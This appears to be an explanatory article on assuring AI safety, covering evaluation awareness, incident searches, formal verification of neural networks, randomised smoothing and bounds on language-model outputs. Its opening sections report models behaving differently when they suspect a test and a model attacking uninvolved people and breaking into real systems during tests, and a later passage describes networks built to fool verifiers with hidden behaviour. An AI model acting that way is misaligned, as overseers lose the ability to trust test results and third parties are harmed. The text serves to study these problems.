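Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect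 descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The worst case for a developer is a model that misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If such a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 clean runs provide any evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.5%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the clean runs alone can't rule it out.

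Developers have published little that would narrow the range. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's activations and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training and greater awareness of being tested could each explain the lower failure rate.

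One partial remedy is to compare tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how often Beam remarked that it might be in a test. Except in jailbreak tests, the rate was about the same as in ordinary traffic, which suggests that the other tests were realistic. However, the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of actual decisions avoids this problem, but it requires a model that people are already using and failures common enough to count.

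### Found failures and failed searches

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model never does a certain thing. It doesn't show how often the failure happens in use, because testers were deliberately looking for it. It may not show how to fix the problem either. Foretellix points out that if a developer retrains the model on the failing example, only further testing can show whether this removed the whole fault or just some instances of it.

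A model's belief that a situation is simulated is a poor reason to dismiss what it does there. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

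A search that finds nothing is evidence against a flaw only to the extent that it would have found one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular hidden flaw. At AuditBench's miss rates of 49% for the easiest group of models and 78% for the hardest, a search that finds nothing would lower that probability only to 33% or 44%, respectively.

Even a very large search can miss a serious failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found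 the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the larger search worked, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search could be worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of incident.

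## Can a property of a neural network be proved?

Tests and searches cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set, and it works well for small networks. Its limits are the time a proof can take, errors in the programs that produce proofs, and the difficulty of stating the property that people care about.

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

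f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. Proving that none exists is harder, because X usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one.

### A network that tells aircraft how to turn

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early version that used neural networks. The system originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so the developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

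Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft come too close in altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used.

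Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for these networks. Under one of them, the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within given ranges of distance and speed. Engineers can state this exactly because the inputs are physical quantities, not pixels. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, engineers could have concluded from the 3/n rule only that fewer than two encounters in a million go wrong.

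Their program, Reluplex, proved most of the properties and also found a real fault. In one region where the only acceptable advice was "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn, it found an input for which the network advised something else. The network's advice there also differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks on which Reluplex reached an answer, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the property was mistaken.

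The proofs were slow. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. That property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers are now far faster. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, proved the same property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

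### Why exact verification can take exponential time

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the step after each sum. In many networks this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is active if its input z is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could quickly determine whether the property holds. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

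Katz and colleagues argued that no trick avoids this problem in general, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can calculate whether that clause holds:

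1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs must also be 0 or 1, or close to it, and the first version of the proof did not ensure this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) fixes the proof with two ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The paper also proves that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one layer of ReLUs and one output. But if the number of ReLUs is limited, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

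NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had fixed the states of about 10% of the ReLUs, the others often had only one possible state left.

### One example by three methods

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how modern verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is always above −0.25.

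The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is correct but too low to prove the claim, because it combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, which occurs only when both inputs are 0, with the largest value of the second, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.

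A linear relaxation keeps track of how the quantities depend on the inputs. The first ReLU is always active or zero, so it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second can be in either state. Between −1 and 1, though, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which is (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second ReLU with this line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −0.5. The bound is better, but still below −0.25.

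The third method splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is active and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never below 0.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also never below 0.

Together the cases cover every input, so y is never below 0 and the claim is proved.

### From the example to α,β-CROWN

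The first two methods are forms of bound propagation, which pushes bounds through a network layer by layer. It is fast and works well on graphics processors, but the bounds can become very loose in deep networks. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Interval arithmetic allows all 100 inputs to take their worst values at once, so the neuron's range is ten times as wide as each input's. After seven such layers, the range could be ten million times as wide.

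Bound propagation is sound because its bounds are never too optimistic. It is incomplete because a bound may be too loose to show whether the claim is true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that splitting the problem into cases can make it complete. The combined method, branch and bound, keeps a list of unsolved cases. It calculates a bound for one case and removes that case if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise, it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. The search ends when the list is empty or the verifier has found a counterexample.

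A verifier can split on the state of a ReLU, as in the example, or cut the set of inputs into smaller boxes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes these as the two common strategies. In the example, one ReLU split was enough, whereas halving the inputs and using the linear relaxation on each box takes three cuts and leaves four boxes to check. Cutting inputs can still be a good choice for ACAS Xu, since halving each of its five inputs once gives only 32 boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

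The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. α and β are two kinds of parameters that it adjusts to tighten its bounds.

Each α is the slope of a line drawn below a ReLU. When the input z can be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z), and the best choice of α depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the output is ReLU(z) − z, with z between −1 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives a lower bound of −1, while setting it to 1 gives 0, the true minimum. The verifier searches for good values of α by following gradients, much as training does for a network's parameters.

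The β numbers let the verifier use the constraint that a split adds. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound for x₁ − 0.5x₂ in the case where x₁ is at least x₂. Over the whole square of inputs, the lowest value is −0.5, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but that point is outside the case. Within the case, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) for any positive β never raises the expression. The minimum of the new expression over the square is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes 0.5x₁, and the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.

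### What verifiers can settle today

The best comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, in which the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of similar cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, with an average limit of about 140 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled the most, 3,164, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It also won in 2025, with 2,575 instances settled to 2,437 for second-placed NeuralSAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The instances differed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress.

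Vibecheck took second place in 2026, settling 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It beat verifiers that specialists had developed over several years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

Splitting accounts for much of the leaders' success. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation, including the α step, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

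The table shows α,β-CROWN's results for some of the 24 groups of instances.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sorting sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
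| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 94% doesn't show how often a verifier would succeed on a network from industry, because people chose the instances partly because they were tractable. Benchmarks entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for them. The team that develops α,β-CROWN made the networks in its vision-transformer benchmark shallow and narrow because ordinary vision transformers are so hard to verify. It also simplified an object detector by replacing its main part with a much smaller network. Almost a third of all instances involve the tiny sentence-sorting networks. But designers also removed many instances that were too easy, so the rate could be either too high or too low for networks from industry.

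Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property in its group. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs with one possible state. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply activations by each other and use functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. For networks as large as current language models, developers have to look for other kinds of guarantee.

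Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify over 95% of German road signs correctly. The 45 properties tested across the three networks allow each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 shades, depending on the instance. No tool proved any of these properties, and α,β-CROWN showed that 36 are false by finding counterexamples.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs more likely to succeed by changing how they train the network. In certified training, the computer calculates bounds on the outputs for a small box of inputs around each training image, then adjusts the parameters to improve the worst output that those bounds allow. With intervals alone this is very restrictive, since it penalises a network for outputs it could never produce. Newer methods therefore mix two losses:

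L = (1 − κ) · L_attack + κ · L_interval

L_attack is the loss on the worst input that an adversarial search finds, L_interval is the loss on the worst output that interval arithmetic allows, and κ sets the balance between them.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photographs, and on the 200-category set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the limit alters the answer. α,β-CROWN was allowed to run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

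| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| 200 categories, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| 200 categories, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

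A change of 8/255 is eight shades out of 255, which a person would barely notice. To get proofs at that level for about 35% of the images, the developers accepted an accuracy of about 57% on unaltered images, when ordinary networks exceed 90%. No carmaker would accept that many extra errors in return for protection against changes that rarely occur by chance. Less accuracy is lost when the proofs cover smaller changes, and the loss might be acceptable where attackers can alter a network's inputs directly.

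Most of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy reflects real weaknesses. For the standard network at 8/255, the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images. About 20% of the images were therefore classified correctly but had a counterexample within eight shades, so more computing time would not produce proofs for them.

The verifier's time limit matters more for the wide network at 2/255. This network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but more than twice as many unsettled images. If every unsettled property were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be the better one, and may have a lower certified accuracy only because the verifier ran out of time.

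### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a mistake in it can produce a proof of something false. The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, largely because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

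Such mistakes are hard to detect when the property is difficult to verify. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers check it by running the network. But if one tool reports a proof and no other tool settles the question, the organisers have no counterexample to check. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in the vision-transformer benchmark, but its results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an outside program it used. In 2026 a different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs counted as correct because nobody produced a counterexample. They may be correct, but the benchmark can't confirm it, since its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

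In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find. They picked a random small change to an image and trained the network to give a wrong answer, by a small margin, for that change, while also training it to resist the changes that an adversarial search found. They then discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger search could find. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for one of the remaining images must be wrong. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT using 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks.

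In the 2026 competition's version of SoundnessBench, the exact method α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's standard adversarial search found none. These networks were designed to defeat searches, so the difference would usually be smaller.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about how a network behaves when it runs, because most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

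Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed because it used rounded arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) then showed that rounding errors could invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour depending on it, which misled every verifier they tested. This matters most when a developer gets a network from a supplier they don't trust, who could build in a backdoor that appears only on the developer's hardware.

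For an honestly trained network, rounding mainly causes problems when an output is very close to the limit. This happened in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

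Developers can avoid much of the problem by using networks that calculate only with whole numbers, or a verifier that allows for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the allowance has to match the machine on which the network will run, and Szász and colleagues argue that covering the variation between real machines takes much more computation.

### Proofs that another program can check

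Engineers can have a large verifier produce a proof and check that proof with a much simpler program, so they don't have to trust the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this method for Marabou. The proof is a tree that records every split into cases, and each final case includes a short calculation showing that it contains no counterexample.

For the two-ReLU example, the tree has one split and two final cases. A counterexample would need y to be −0.25 or less. In the first case, y = 2x₂ and x₂ is at least 0, so a counterexample would mean that 0 ≤ −0.25. The second case leads to the same contradiction through y = x₁ + x₂. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right, however the verifier found them. If the verifier made a rounding error, the sums are wrong and the checker gives a warning.

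The weakness of this approach is that the proofs can be very large. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof may need a separate calculation for every case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of case splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a method always produced short proofs, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most theorists doubt.

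Many proofs can still be shortened. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but that the proof doesn't need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut the time to check them by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

The checker could contain mistakes too, but it is small enough for people to verify by conventional methods. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic and is written in a language with its own theorem prover. The checker's developers had proved that parts of it follow the rules of linear algebra and were working on the rest.

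The competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, since engineers could rely on their results without reviewing code that an AI agent wrote. But a checked proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding in the network's own calculations.

### Why a proof about pixels doesn't show that pedestrians are seen

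Most proofs about image networks concern images that differ only slightly from one photograph. If every pixel of a SMIRK image may change by up to two shades, there are about 10^252,000 such images. That is too many to test, though they all look the same to a person. A slight camera movement that shifts the picture by one pixel can change pixels at the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall by 100 shades, far more than the two the proof covers.

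A network can also be robust to small changes and still be wrong. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove it immediately. Competition properties avoid this by requiring the correct label, but a person supplies that label, and it applies only to that photograph and its box. Proving the property for 10,000 photographs gives a certified accuracy, which is an average over a test set. If none of the photographs shows a wheelchair user, the proofs provide no evidence about how the detector handles wheelchair users.

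Of the competition's networks, the object detectors are the most similar to SMIRK's. They take pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth of SMIRK's resolution. The property to be proved is that, after any small change to the picture, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. This is useful evidence that slight noise won't make the network miss an object it had detected, but it doesn't apply to objects the network had already missed.

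Researchers have tried to define sets of images that mean more to engineers. One benchmark uses a detailed 3D scan of rooms to calculate how every pixel changes when a camera moves or turns, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. These proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but they don't cover puddles, for example, if the generator never draws them, so someone still has to show that real taxiways look like the generated pictures.

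The sentence-sorting networks have a similar problem. They are meant for uses such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Another model first turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers, and the property covers a box of points that includes several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of these boxes, but a counterexample may be harmless because it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A new rewording may also fall outside the box.

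Proofs are most informative when the inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu. Even there, proving that the network gives the intended advice doesn't prove that aircraft following it won't collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Two of the competition's benchmarks include equations for how the controlled system moves. In one, the tools check safety conditions over the whole range of states the designers consider, and α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples to the other six. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The proofs hold for a real machine only if it moves as the equations predict.

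## What can be guaranteed for models too large for exact proof?

An exact verifier must determine whether a claim holds for every input in a set, which is infeasible for most large networks. Researchers can still get weaker guarantees for bigger models. They can accept a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong, or guarantee a limit on how often a model gives a bad answer to one particular prompt. A more ambitious proposal would prove that a system's effects on the world are acceptable, whatever happens inside its network.

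### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing puts a vote around an image classifier. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change to the image this vote can tolerate. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

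R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The radius measures the change to the whole image as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Turning one value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture shifts each value by only about three quarters of a shade. The noise typically shifts each value by over 100 shades, so it masks small changes.

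Changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds, which prevents the vote from changing abruptly. In the worst case, the boundary between the winning answer and the others is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, where the winner could lose its majority.

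This argument uses nothing about the classifier except its answers, so it works for a network of any size or design.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can try every noisy copy, so developers estimate p from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and allowed each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying all 50,000 test pictures at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that is almost ten times faster because it treats the network as linear around each picture to calculate the effect of the noise.

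Adding copies enlarges the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p stays below 100%, just as a test without failures can't prove that the failure rate is zero. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 3.8σ, compared with 3.2σ for 10,000.

A system in use can skip the certificate and vote over fewer copies of each picture. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per picture on their hardware, which would have been too slow for SMIRK's camera, which supplies an image every 0.1 seconds. The program also declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

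Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because noisy pictures are harder to recognise. Developers can recover some of the loss by cleaning each copy with a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's errors cause the classifier to make mistakes, so they trained the classifier on noise chosen to make those errors as harmful as possible. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each smoothed classifier got right with a certificate of at least the given radius, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

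| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so each of their figures could be off by about nine points. The improvement since 2019 is still too large to be due to chance.

These radii are small if an attacker can change every pixel. Protecting an ImageNet picture against a change of one shade in every value requires a radius of 1.52, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of pictures at a radius of 1.5. Protecting the same picture against a change of eight shades, the larger limit in the verification competition's CIFAR-10 tests, would require a radius of about 12. Smoothing is therefore better suited to changes that affect a few pixels strongly or many pixels very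 slightly. Like an exact proof about pixels, it shows that an answer is stable but does not show that the answer is correct.

### Bounding the probability of a bad response

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply 99 times and a harmful one the next. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a check. These limits are certain to hold, unlike estimates of rare outputs from samples.

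BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, in which the probability of each response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick the likeliest response that is still unsettled, whether or not it is finished.
2. If the response is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each extended response to the tree.
3. If it is finished, run the check and add its probability to the total for passes or the total for failures.
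4. Set the lower bound to the total for passes and the upper bound to 1 minus the total for failures.

This is a form of branch and bound, and the bounds are valid whenever the program stops.

Suppose a user asks how to contact an employee named Ann, every reply is exactly two words long, and a reply fails the check if it contains her private address.

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
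| Run the model on the prompt: "Sorry" 60%, "Email" 30%, "Call" 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Extend "Sorry": "Sorry, no" 54%, "Sorry, private" 6% | 0 | 1 |
| Check "Sorry, no": pass | 0.54 | 1 |
| Extend "Email": "Email" with Ann's address 24%, "Email reception" 6% | 0.54 | 1 |
| Check "Email" with Ann's address: fail | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The unsettled replies have a combined probability of 22%, so the model passes the check between 54% and 76% of the time, whatever those replies contain. If the developer requires a 90% pass rate, three runs of the model are enough to show that it falls short of that on this prompt.

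A verifier that extends one response per run is fastest when it takes the most likely response first, because a response is never more probable than its own beginning. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order can settle everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

### Results on five language models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a benchmark request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They called a prompt risky if the response had more than a 10% chance of failing the check, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER placed in each group and how many it left unclassified.

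| Model (parameters) | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER settled about two thirds of these cases, taking roughly two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a method that samples whole responses and calculates equally certain bounds from them. With the same budget, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task but only 1.2 times as many on the coding task. Sampling is less efficient because every sample requires generating a complete response, and a repeated response adds no information.

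A "safe" prompt in this table may still produce a bad response one time in ten. That is a very weak standard for a model that answers millions of requests, and BEAVER can't easily meet a stricter one. To save memory, it keeps only the most likely next tokens, which cover 99% of the probability at each step, and counts the rest as unsettled. Losing 1% at each of 32 tokens would leave about 27% unsettled, which is too much to prove even a 90% pass rate.

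Long responses cause a similar problem. The experiments capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, but an agent's output can run to thousands. In the coding and toxicity tasks, BEAVER stopped once every unsettled response had a probability below 0.1%. If the most likely next token always had a 90% probability, even the most likely response would fall below that limit after 66 tokens, and BEAVER would stop without settling any response longer than that.

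Each result also covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues partly get around this by drawing prompts at random from a large collection and applying ordinary statistics to the results. In a third task, which checked for leaked email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model. The figure does not apply to prompts unlike those in the collection.

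BEAVER accepts any check that a computer can run and always gives the same verdict on the same text. The toxicity check was a trained classifier, so the guarantee applies to what that classifier flags, including its mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders usually can't use it on a closed model, although the developer can.

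People who read only a model's reasoning can miss risks in its final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the notes that two reasoning models wrote before answering, then bounded the probability that the final answer would pass. When the notes contained a secure draft of the code, the answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Bounds that can only show a model is unsafe

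BEAVER explores likely responses first, so finding very rare harmful ones requires a more directed search. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) collect examples of harmful and harmless responses to a prompt and compare the model's average activations on each. Their program then extends the responses that are both fairly probable and close to the harmful pattern. When a response fails the check, the program adds its probability to the total.

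The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, because the program counts only failures it has found. If the activations are a poor guide, the program finds fewer failures and the bound is lower but still correct.

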